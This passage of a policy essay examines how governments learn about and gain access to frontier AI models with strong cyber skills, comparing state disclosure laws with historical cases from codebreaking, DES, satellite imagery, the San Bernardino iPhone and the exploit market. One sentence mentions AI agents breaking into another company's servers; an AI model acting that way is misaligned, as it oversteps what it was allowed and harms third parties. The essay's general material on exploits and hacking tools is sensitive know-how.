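For an internal model, regulators have only the company's account. When a model is on sale, they can also ask customers, researchers and rivals, who all learn something about it. The American state laws require summaries but not the underlying test results. Charnock and colleagues add that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a company should disclose about its internal use.

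This also makes stronger powers difficult to use, because an official with the right to demand a model's weights first has to know that the model exists. Kwon and Casper compare this unfavourably with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data. Nuclear regulators have the advantage that nobody can hide a power station, but AI companies' data centres are also large and expensive, and inspectors could work there if a legislature gave them the power.

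Companies have good reasons to resist detailed reporting. A description of an unreleased model could help competitors, and a state office that held reports on every leading company's hacking tools would be an obvious target for spies. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine already handle similar confidential information, though building such a system requires secure facilities and expert staff.

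### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a large Californian company starts using a model with Mythos-level cyber skill on 1 January 2027 (day 0) and never releases it. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Staff in California, New York and Illinois use it, nothing goes wrong, and the company tells governments only what the law requires. It sends the states summaries every three months, most recently just before day 0.

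| Authority | What it would learn | By what day |
|---|---|---|
| US federal bodies, including the NSA, CISA and CAISI | Nothing | Never |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for internal use, which might not mention the model's skill at finding flaws | Day 90 |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | That the company develops or operates frontier models, then a summary much like California's | Registration before day 0, summary by day 90 |
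| Illinois | Probably a confidential account of internal risks, then whatever an audit covers | Audits from day 365 at the earliest |
| The EU's AI Office | If the Act applies, that the model passes the compute threshold. Otherwise nothing | Probably before day 0, if at all |
| The British government | Nothing | Never |
| The public | The company's general safety framework, but nothing specific to this model | Already published |

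If Biden's order were still in force, the Commerce Department would have heard about the training before day 0.

Under a quarterly schedule, a company can use a new model for up to 90 days before it has to tell the state. If companies start using new models at random points between reports, the average wait is about 45 days. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began using it, so a company can easily follow the law and still announce a model publicly before it has to tell the state. A company could wait twice as long if it negotiated a six-month schedule that the state accepted as reasonable.

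An incident could require earlier disclosure. If the company discovered a critical safety incident on day 30, it would have to tell New York by day 33 and California by day 45. If lives were in imminent danger, it would have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But if the model broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did, both states might still not learn of it until the day 90 summary.

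None of the authorities in the table would receive details of the flaws the model had found or be able to use the model to look for more.

### Does weak regulation cause the gap?

Weak regulation is a good explanation when a government doesn't know that a model exists. Since January 2025, no federal rule has required companies to report that they are training a powerful model. A reporting duty would help in cases like the America First Policy Institute's example of a successor to Mythos 5 that finished training in June 2026. Officials may have heard about that model privately, but no law guaranteed that they would.

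Anthropic voluntarily told CISA and CAISI about Mythos Preview, yet CISA waited about nine weeks after the announcement to use it. The main obstacles seem to have been Anthropic's choice of partners and the administration's dispute with the company, and a disclosure law would have affected neither.

The European case also doesn't fit well with the theory that strong disclosure rules give governments access to models. The EU had a much stronger statute than Britain, which relied on voluntary access. Yet Britain was testing Mythos Preview by April, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had no Mythos model until September.

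We can't conclude from this comparison that regulation slowed European access, because it covers only two cases and they differ in many ways. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so it could not use them for most of the wait. ENISA got Mythos 5 within 39 days of that date, but there is no evidence that the new powers were the reason. Britain also had experienced testers and a working relationship with Anthropic, and the American export controls of June complicated Europe's negotiations. The comparison does show that a strong statute was not enough to get the model quickly.

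The more basic problem is that these laws require companies to inform governments about a model but don't give governments the right to use it. Officials learn that the model exists and perhaps what risks it poses. They can then warn hospitals, speed up patching or ask the company for access. To search its own code with the model, a government also needs the company's agreement or the legal power to compel access, as well as enough computing power and staff.

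None of the laws in force gives a government the right to use a model that a company has kept secret. The European Commission's power to demand access comes closest, but it exists to check that companies are following the AI Act. ENISA, the EU agency that helps defend European networks, does not have this power. The proposed American bill would have the Energy Department obtain a model's weights to evaluate it, which would not help an agency that wants to scan its tax software.

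Under a federal version of SB 53, CISA might have received a summary about Mythos Preview in March 2026. It would still have needed Anthropic to offer it access to the model and the White House to let it accept.

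## Earlier gaps in codebreaking and cryptography

*Cryptography* is the design of ciphers that keep messages secret, and *cryptanalysis* is the work of breaking them. In 1917 a private laboratory in Illinois was better at breaking ciphers than the US government. By the 1970s governments were several years ahead of university researchers on some important ideas. The researchers did not know this, and their guesses about what the government was hiding were often wrong.

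### Riverbank Laboratories

When the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917, neither the War Department nor the Navy Department had any group for intercepting enemy messages, let alone solving them. William Friedman, later the Army's leading codebreaker, recalled this in lectures the NSA published. The few experts were scattered. Two of them, Army captains Parker Hitt and Joseph Mauborgne, worked on ciphers part-time, as Hatch notes in *The Dawn of American Cryptology, 1900-1917*.

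The largest group of codebreakers worked for George Fabyan, a wealthy businessman who ran Riverbank Laboratories in Geneva, Illinois. Fabyan had assembled the group to find messages that he believed Francis Bacon had hidden in Shakespeare's plays. No such messages existed, but Friedman, then the laboratory's geneticist, and his wife Elizebeth learned a good deal about ciphers from the search.

Officials in Washington knew about Riverbank because they were sending it work. They obtained copies of coded telegrams from telegraph offices, by means Friedman called "entirely surreptitious", and most came from the Mexican government. Riverbank solved nearly all of those. Officials could check the results because anyone with the recovered key could decipher a Mexican telegram and get the same text. The Shakespeare readings were harder to reproduce, and Riverbank's own students usually found only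 a word or two where their teacher found long passages.

The Army set up its own code and cipher section, MI-8, on 10 June 1917, according to an NSA *pre 1952 timeline*. By then the country had been at war for about nine weeks without an official codebreaking bureau, while Riverbank had been operating since the previous autumn. Riverbank remained useful for a time after MI-8 was created. DVIDS's *Friedman Testifies in Hindu Conspiracy Trial (19 OCT 1917)* reports that in September the Friedmans received a stack of intercepted letters for the trial of German and Hindu activists accused of violating American neutrality. Riverbank also taught Army officers in courses of about six weeks.

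Friedman said Fabyan had spent many thousands of dollars of his own money on the training. *Mysterious Checks from Mauborgne to Fabyan* (Bellovin, 2014) describes four cheques, worth $145 in total, that Mauborgne wrote to Fabyan in 1917 and 1918. Bellovin infers that the Army was paying part of the cost through Mauborgne, one of its officers, but he found no record that it reimbursed him. Even if Bellovin is right, Fabyan did most of the work for free.

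Fabyan wanted influence over American codebreaking in return. He intercepted official letters about Friedman's Army commission and delayed it for almost a year. Friedman joined in May 1918 and served in France, then went back to Riverbank after the war because Fabyan offered him money and more freedom. The Army hired him again at the end of 1920. This time the Friedmans told Fabyan only a few days before they left, so he could not interfere.

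The gap closed mainly because the government hired the people who had the skill. John Manly, an English professor who had advised Riverbank, was in the Army by October 1917 and briefly ran MI-8. The Army soon also had experts who could judge private work. In the 1920s the Navy was considering a large purchase of cipher machines from the inventor Edward Hebern. Friedman thought the machine was weaker than the Navy believed, and proved it by solving ten test messages.

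In the early twentieth century, a government could set up a codebreaking bureau quickly, because it needed intercepted messages, a few talented people and somewhere for them to work. Parliament had shut down Britain's secret codebreaking offices after a scandal in 1844, and Britain had none when war broke out in 1914. Within months it had set up Room 40, which later deciphered the Zimmermann Telegram, a German offer of alliance to Mexico.

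### Public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages with an ordinary cipher first had to share a secret key. For armed forces, this meant distributing and guarding huge quantities of keys. James Ellis, who worked for the communications security arm of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had assumed like everyone else that this was unavoidable. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he credits a 1944 Bell Telephone Laboratories report with changing his mind.

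The report proposed that the person receiving a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear speech mixed with noise, but the receiver knew the noise and could subtract it, so the callers needed no shared key. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the US government had promptly classified the idea.

In January 1970 Ellis showed that written messages could, in principle, work the same way. His argument used three enormous tables that everyone can read.

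1. The recipient picks a secret random number *k*, looks it up in the first table to get *x*, and sends *x* to the sender.
2. The sender uses *x* and the second table to turn the message *p* into an encrypted message *z*.
3. The recipient uses *k* and the third table to turn *z* back into *p*.

An eavesdropper has *x*, *z* and the tables. But if the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards from *x* to *k*. Ellis had shown that such tables could exist, but he had not found a practical way to make them.

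His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, keeps them secret, and sends out only their product *N*. To encrypt a number *M*, the sender raises it to the power *N*, divides by *N* and transmits the remainder:

*C* = *M*^*N* mod *N*.

Suppose the primes are 3 and 5, so *N* is 15, and the message is 7. Dividing 7^15 by 15 leaves a remainder of 13, which the sender transmits. The recipient works with each prime separately. Dividing 13^3 by 5 leaves 2, and dividing 13 by 3 leaves 1. The message must be 7, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 1 when divided by 3. The recipient uses the factors to find the power 3, which works because 3 × 3 leaves 1 when divided by 5 − 1. Anyone can factor 15, but if *N* has hundreds of digits, an eavesdropper has no practical way to find the primes.

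This is a special case of RSA, the method that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published at MIT. A third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *x*^*a* is divided by an agreed large number. The other does the same with a secret number *b*. Both can then calculate the remainder for *x*^*ab*, but an eavesdropper can't. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American academics, published almost the same method. The dates below come from Ellis's references.

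| Idea | Secret GCHQ report | Open publication | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical method using primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

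The last lead was probably longer than three months, because Ellis writes that Williamson had the idea well before he wrote it up. Schneier dates the idea to 1974.

GCHQ kept this work secret after the Americans caught up, and published Ellis's history only in December 1997, 21 years after Diffie and Hellman's main paper. Ellis explained that cryptographers get the most value from their work by telling potential enemies as little as possible. GCHQ released his original 1970 papers in 2016, alongside a speech by its director at MIT (The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*).

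Ellis was describing his own achievement, but Schneier reported in 1998 that experts thought the claims were valid. Diffie also accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

It is hard to know how much GCHQ gained from being first, since Ellis deliberately left out any applications. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman, who made the discovery openly, with ideas behind most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet. Those ideas include digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Ellis's history doesn't mention a secret equivalent of them.

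The secret researchers were not ahead on everything. Ellis concedes that nobody in his closed community had anticipated an early public-key scheme by Ralph Merkle and Hellman, though it turned out to be weak. Friedman writes that in 1933 the US Army's codebreakers found a general way to solve a German cipher from the First World War, and that he later came across a similar method in a French general's 1925 book.

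### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, record the message that made a machine pay out money, and resend it repeatedly. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977.

The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Many people suspected that the NSA, which had advised IBM, had added a hidden weakness so that it could read the messages. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that he and his IBM colleagues knew of a powerful attack called *differential cryptanalysis* by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. After talks with the NSA, they kept the design rules secret because the rules would have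 revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but other researchers could test his explanation because they had found the attack themselves by 1994.

DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the secret key and passes the result through eight *S-boxes*, small tables that replace six bits with four. An attacker can't follow a message through the rounds for long, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box.

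In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker follows the difference between two messages instead. Write ⊕ for the operation that marks where two strings of bits differ. If the pieces of the two messages entering an S-box are *a* and *b*, and the key bits are *k*, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows how the two inputs differ. Because some output differences are more common than others, the attacker can also guess how the outputs will differ. If the guesses hold through enough rounds, the attacker can start to work out the key.

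IBM's team chose the S-box tables so that no input difference would produce any one output difference more than a quarter of the time. They also arranged the connections between rounds so that a difference would spread to many S-boxes. An attacker who has to guess the output difference at ten S-boxes will get them all right at most (1/4)^10 of the time, or about once in a million, if the guesses are independent. With twenty S-boxes, the limit is about once in a trillion.

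Researchers outside IBM and the NSA rediscovered the technique in stages. One published a related attack on a Japanese cipher in 1988, and Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy first published the method in 1990, and Shamir and Eli Biham soon followed with several papers. By then, IBM and the NSA had been ahead of the published research for about sixteen years.

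The design held up well. Biham and Shamir's best attack on the full cipher required the attacker to choose about 1.6 × 10^14 messages and have them encrypted with the secret key. That is more than 1,200 terabytes of data, and Coppersmith reasonably calls the attack infeasible.

The suspicion of the NSA had some basis, though. According to an encyclopedia article in the educational library SolarSPELL, the agency helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes but also pressed it to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key was 256 times easier to find by trying every possibility than a 64-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for about $250,000 that found a DES key this way in under three days. The critics were right to worry about the NSA's influence, but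 the weakness was in the key length, which was public.

### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

After Diffie and Hellman's paper, academics published work that the NSA would have preferred to keep secret. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its members might break the arms export rules by publishing on cryptography. The NSA said he had written as a private citizen. Hellman's group presented its work that October anyway.

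The government also had the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When someone applies for a patent, a defence agency can tell the patent office that publishing the invention would harm national security. The office must then order the inventor to keep it secret, and anyone who breaks the order can go to prison for up to two years. The act covers even inventions made entirely with private money.

In 1978 the US patent office issued two secrecy orders that became notorious. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other covered an inexpensive voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Davida and the Seattle group went to the press, and the government withdrew both orders within months. Secrecy orders were a poor way to control academic research, because a mathematician could publish a theorem without applying for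 a patent.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The NSA had floated the idea of compulsory review by law. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary experiment instead:

- The NSA would tell researchers which topics concerned it and invite them to send in papers before publication.
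- It would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
- If the author objected, a committee of five would advise both sides. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
- The author could still publish, whatever the committee advised.

Davida dissented. He thought the NSA had not shown that open research did any harm, and that even voluntary restraint would damage the field.

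Some academics and companies sent papers to the NSA for review, and it didn't object to most of them. For a professor, the main drawback was a short delay. But researchers who disliked the review could ignore it, and so could anyone working abroad. The review mattered less as the field grew and became more international.

The system failed in 1989. Xerox submitted a paper by Merkle, who then worked there, on ciphers that ran quickly in ordinary software. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company complied. But a reader who disagreed gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

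The patent office was still issuing secrecy orders in early 1987, when it imposed one on Shamir and two Israeli colleagues for a method of proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had already described the work at conferences, and the order was so clearly impractical that the office soon withdrew it. The episode shows that one agency's voluntary scheme does not necessarily restrain other agencies.

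### PGP and the Clipper chip

Strong encryption reached the general public in June 1991, when the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It combined a public-key method with an ordinary cipher and ran on a home computer. US export rules treated such software as a weapon, but copies soon circulated abroad. The government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the rules were more lenient for printed books than for software.

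In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. The plan was voluntary for the public, but the government hoped to make the chip standard by buying it in large numbers.

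Few people wanted a telephone whose key the government held, and foreign customers had even less reason to buy one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the Clipper chip's encryption while defeating the part that let investigators recover the key. By 1996 the administration had effectively abandoned Clipper. That year it moved most commercial encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls, and in 2000 it largely freed commercial encryption for export.

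The controls had some effect while they lasted. American companies often sold foreign customers versions of their products with 40-bit keys, which were 65,536 times easier to find by exhaustive search than DES keys. This presumably helped intelligence agencies. But the controls could not keep strong encryption from determined foreign users, who could download PGP for free.

### Would the same methods work for AI?

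Hiring worked well for the Army because Friedman's skill went with him. An engineer who leaves an AI company for the NSA brings useful knowledge but not the weights of the company's models. The agency would still need the company's permission to use those models, or the means to train its own.

A secrecy order would probably have little effect on an AI company that does not seek a patent on its model. Like a delayed release, it could also widen the gap, because the company could keep using the model. In one respect, secrecy should work better for models than it did for GCHQ. A clever academic could rediscover Cocks's method with pencil and paper, but a rival has to pay for a training run to match a frontier model. So far, though, companies have often matched frontier models within months.

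Researchers could skip the 1981 review without penalty, as developers can skip the voluntary framework of August 2026, and in both cases the NSA had an intelligence interest in the results. In 1981 the agency wanted to stop dangerous ideas from spreading, while in 2026 the government also wants to find out what companies have. An NSA mathematician could read a whole paper, but testers can only sample what a model does. The 1981 plan had the advantage that its rules were public and an author who disagreed could turn to a committee that the NSA did not control. Nobody has reported an equivalent in the 2026 framework. The earlier system also covered only papers intended for publication, so it would have missed a discovery that a company kept secret, as IBM did with differential cryptanalysis.

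Export controls are much more effective against a model that runs only on its maker's computers. The government never managed to recall PGP, but the order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for every user on the same day. An open-weight model is more like PGP but harder to use, because the largest ones need expensive chips rather than a home computer. A stolen frontier model would fall in between, because the thief would have the complete weights but would need a lot of computing power to run many copies at once.

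## Earlier gaps in aircraft, satellites and hacking tools

Governments can get most codebreaking skill by hiring codebreakers. Aircraft, satellites and communications networks are harder to get by hiring people, because someone has to build them and then agree to sell or share them. In the four cases below, governments eventually got what they wanted by paying for it, but paying did not always give them much control.

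### The Wright brothers and the War Department

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, first flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. They made 105 flights in 1904, the longest about three miles. On 18 January 1905 they wrote to their congressman that their machine already flew, and offered the government either finished machines or everything they had learned, with a licence to use their patents. They did not ask for money for experiments. The War Department's Board of Ordnance and Fortification nevertheless replied that it did not pay for experiments and that a machine must first reach "the stage of practical operation". Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers* reprints the correspondence.

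The Board had some reason to be wary, because it received many letters from inventors of flying machines and the War Department had already spent $50,000 on a powered aeroplane that failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane*. But it could have sent an officer to Dayton to question the brothers and people who had seen them fly. A British Army officer had visited the Wrights there in October 1904 and asked them for a proposal after hearing about their flights.

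By October 1905 the Wrights had flown 24 miles in one flight, and they approached the War Department again. The Board answered that it would not set requirements until someone produced a machine that could fly level with an operator on board. The brothers refused to demonstrate the aeroplane before they had a contract, because they feared onlookers would steal the design. As a compromise, they offered a contract under which the buyer would pay nothing unless the machine passed its trials.

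Foreign governments were more curious but also hesitated. The figures below come mostly from the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*.

| Date | Buyer | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1905 | A French syndicate, for the French military | $200,000 | The option lapsed in April 1906 |
| Mid-1906 | Britain | $100,000 for one aeroplane and instruction, and $100,000 more for the data to build others | Britain refused |
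| May 1907 | US Army | $100,000 | The Board did not have the money |
| February 1908 | US Army | $25,000 | The Army accepted |

Several people pushed the Army to change its mind. In the spring of 1907, President Theodore Roosevelt's office passed on a magazine clipping about the Wrights. That autumn Lieutenant Frank Lahm, an Army officer who had met them in France, wrote that it would be "unfortunate" if the U.S. Army were not the first to acquire the invention (U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission). The Army asked for bids on 23 December 1907 and received 41, most of them fakes. It accepted the Wrights' bid on 8 February 1908, just over three years after their first letter. It took delivery in August 1909 and paid a $5,000 bonus because the machine beat the required speed (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army's Specification No. 486*).

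The Army saved money by waiting but lost the chance of a monopoly. In 1905 the brothers were willing to give their own government exclusive worldwide rights, and they thought an early buyer might gain a lead of several years. By June 1907 they had signed another contract that ruled out giving it those exclusive rights. The United States was lucky that Britain did not buy first. Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised the brothers, warned Wilbur that the British would probably insist on "absolute secrecy" and forbid patents (Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*).

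An AI company can break this kind of deadlock more easily, because it can let officials test a model on the company's own computers without giving them a way to copy it. Officials still have to decide which claims are worth testing, and a small testing body that hears from dozens of companies could make the same mistake as the Board.

### Satellite pictures for sale

For much of the Cold War, only a few states could take detailed photographs of another country from space. A 1992 American law then set up licences for companies to operate satellites and sell such pictures, and a 1994 presidential directive encouraged the industry further. In 1999 the American company Space Imaging launched Ikonos 2, which could distinguish objects about 0.8 metres across, roughly enough to tell a pickup truck from a saloon car. Its pictures cost up to $200 per square kilometre, plus $3,000 for quick delivery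 (Lumpkin, 2001, *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone*). A government with no satellites could now buy pictures of its neighbour's airfields. The resolution of American spy satellites was secret, but an outside analyst estimated that they were probably still about ten times sharper.

The licences came with conditions, which Rowberg's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (2002) set out for Congress. A company had to protect national security and offer each government raw images of its own territory at a reasonable cost. The Commerce Secretary could also stop the company from taking or distributing certain pictures, a power known as *shutter control*. News organisations argued that this was censorship in advance, which American courts very rarely allow. According to Simpson's *Coverage of Terrorism*, one broadcasters' association promised to sue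 the first time the government used the power.

When the bombing of Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001, the government avoided that lawsuit by buying the pictures. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, part of the Pentagon, paid Space Imaging $1,912,500 a month for exclusive rights to every Ikonos image of the war zone (Aviation Week's *SHUTTER CONTROL*). UPI (2001) reported that the agency renewed the deal in November for 30 days and said it would keep the pictures from the public until at least 5 January 2002.

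The monthly fee was low, since at the top list price it would have bought pictures of only about 9,600 square kilometres, or 1.5% of Afghanistan. The company kept its income, and the government avoided a ruling on whether shutter control was legal. The Pentagon also gained some extra coverage, since its own satellites could not cover everywhere at once.

The deal harmed the public because reporters could no longer check the Pentagon's account of the bombing against independent pictures. Simpson cites a Guardian report that officials made the deal on about 10 October, soon after news organisations had tried to buy images of a place where bombs had reportedly killed many civilians, and then backdated it. If that is right, officials made the purchase partly to control the news.

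Exclusive rights also covered only one company. ImageSat, an Israeli-linked firm, was still selling somewhat blurrier pictures of Afghanistan about two weeks after taking them. Rowberg expected both shutter control and exclusive purchases to work less well as more foreign satellites went up.

American rules now take foreign competition into account. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the Commerce Department puts each satellite system into one of three tiers:

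- Tier 1 is for systems whose data is much the same as data already available from sources without an American licence, such as foreign companies.
- Tier 2 is for systems whose only equals are other American-licensed systems.
- Tier 3 is for systems that can collect data nobody else offers.

The government can order temporary limits on imaging only for systems in Tiers 2 and 3. Tier 3 companies may face extra conditions at first, and a system moves down a tier once foreign competitors catch up. This is a fairly sensible way to restrict something that customers can buy elsewhere.

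The US government can also ask companies to withhold images. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, the Californian company Planet Labs told customers it would indefinitely withhold images of the conflict region at the government's request (Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Planet said the government had asked all imaging companies to do this, but its competitor Vantor said nobody had contacted it. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that studies space policy, argued in Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the hold seemed to affect what Americans could find out more than it affected the battlefield. The US government is one of Planet's largest customers, so such a request must be hard to refuse.

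Planet restored the images in early July, about three months later (SatNews, *Breaking Orbital Silence*, 2026). But at the end of November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) again reported that images of the war were being held back at Washington's request.

Two of these rules could carry over to AI. A tier system would relax restrictions on a model once foreign or open-weight models could do the same things. Under a version of the older rule, on images of a government's own territory, a company might have to offer each government whatever its model had found in that government's software. This would help a ministry that could not run the model itself, but the ministry would have to trust the company to search properly.

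### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, an iPhone 5C, but could not open it. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it made the user wait longer and longer between guesses. Without these protections, a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in 13 minutes, at Apple's figure of about 80 milliseconds per guess.

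On 16 February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the protections. Apple refused, arguing that such software would put every iPhone at risk. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government told the court that an outside party had shown it another way to open the phone. A week later the government said it had opened the phone, and it dropped the case, so no court decided whether the government could force Apple to help.

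The FBI's director, James Comey, implied that the method had cost more than $1.3 million. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said it cost $900,000. In 2021 the Washington Post identified the seller as Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm. Azimuth had built the method around a flaw in Mozilla code that Apple used in the iPhone. According to the Post, Mozilla fixed the flaw a month or two after the FBI opened the phone, apparently as part of routine work, and the method stopped working.

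The FBI might have avoided the court fight. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI unit with the best contacts among hacking firms had started asking them for help only shortly before the government went to court. One firm was already about 90% of the way to a solution. The officials running the case did not realise how close the FBI was to opening the phone, because two of its units had not communicated enough.

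### The market in exploits

Azimuth was part of a large, secretive industry of private firms that find flaws, write exploits and sell them to intelligence agencies, armies and police forces. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, calls the industry a billion-dollar business. About half of the zero-days that Google detected attackers using in 2023 and 2024 came from commercial firms that sell to governments. That share excludes undetected exploits, which are presumably the best ones.

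Governments have depended on private companies for hacking tools since long before Mythos Preview, because they can't find enough exploits themselves. DeSombre Bernsen interviewed about thirty people from the industry and government and found the market difficult for both buyers and sellers. Exploits are becoming harder to find and more expensive, sellers alternate between large contracts and none, and middlemen with government contacts push up the price. A buyer can almost never be sure that an exploit is unique, because another firm may have found the same flaw and sold it to a rival state.

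Models like Mythos could disrupt this market in two ways. Agencies could find flaws more cheaply and so need fewer outside suppliers. Software makers with the same models could also find and patch more flaws, which would make each exploit less valuable and hurt agencies that had just spent a million dollars on one. It is hard to say which effect will be larger for difficult targets such as phones, because most published Mythos results concern other kinds of software.

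The FBI's purchase suggests another way to narrow the gap. The bureau paid someone to open one phone and did not learn how the method worked. A government that can't obtain a company's model could pay the company to search a particular system. This would be quicker than negotiating for the model, but the government would have to show the company its code.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

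An agency that learns of a zero-day has to choose between using it and reporting it. The US government makes this choice through the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. "Equities" here means the interests of different agencies. The process dates from about 2010, and the White House published its current charter in November 2017. It works roughly as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw which is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA.
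2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether the flaw matters to them.
3. The agencies concerned try to agree. If they can't, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker, normally within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, the board looks at the decision again every year.

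The board weighs how widely people use the software, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, how valuable it is for spying or police work, and how disclosure would affect companies and foreign relations.

People disagree about how often the government should keep software flaws secret. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, argued in 2017 that disclosing all of them would be dangerous and would not make networks secure. Schneier replied in *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (2017) that disclosure greatly improves security, especially when zero-days are so hard to keep secret. Events that year supported his point about secrecy. Someone had stolen an NSA exploit for Windows and published it in April. In May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, which locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March,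 so most victims were organisations that had not installed it.

The process also has exceptions, and one of them applied to the San Bernardino method. In April 2016 the FBI said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency could be in the same position if its contract with an AI company let it use an exploit but kept the underlying flaw confidential.

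No equivalent process binds the company. The charter requires the NSA to submit a flaw it finds with Mythos for review, but if Anthropic finds the same flaw, it can decide by itself whom to tell and when. Anthropic has chosen to report flaws to maintainers, but another company could sell them. A few legal limits would still apply, such as export controls and laws against breaking into other people's computers.

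The existing process would probably struggle with the number of flaws these models find. The government disclosed 39 flaws through it in the 2023 fiscal year, according to an official summary made public in 2025. Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 to open-source maintainers by early November 2026. A board that debates each flaw could not handle thousands, so officials would need a simple default, such as reporting everything unless an agency objects within a few days.

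### Starlink in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX. Musk switched it on within hours, and the first terminals arrived on 28 February. Ukraine had no comparable service of its own, and its forces soon depended on Starlink to communicate and guide drones.

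SpaceX provided part of the service for free, and governments and private donors paid for many of the terminals. CNN reported that in September 2022 the company asked the Pentagon to take over the cost, which it estimated at more than $120 million for the rest of that year and nearly $400 million for the following twelve months. Musk publicly withdrew the request a few days after the report.

The best-known dispute concerns Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. They relied on Starlink, lost their connection and washed ashore. A year later Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk said he had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast during the attack. Musk denied this, saying that the service had never been active there and that he had refused an emergency request to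 activate it. He feared SpaceX would become complicit in "a major act of war".

Isaacson then corrected his account to say that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had refused to extend it when they asked. Musk likewise said that he had declined to switch the service on. He added that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president to activate it.

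Separately, Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown in parts of Ukraine that did have service, including some of the Kherson region. According to Reuters, he gave the order in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Even by Musk's account, a private citizen decided whether an allied military could carry out a major attack. A government would normally make such a decision, with intelligence that Musk did not have, though he may have been right to worry about escalation.

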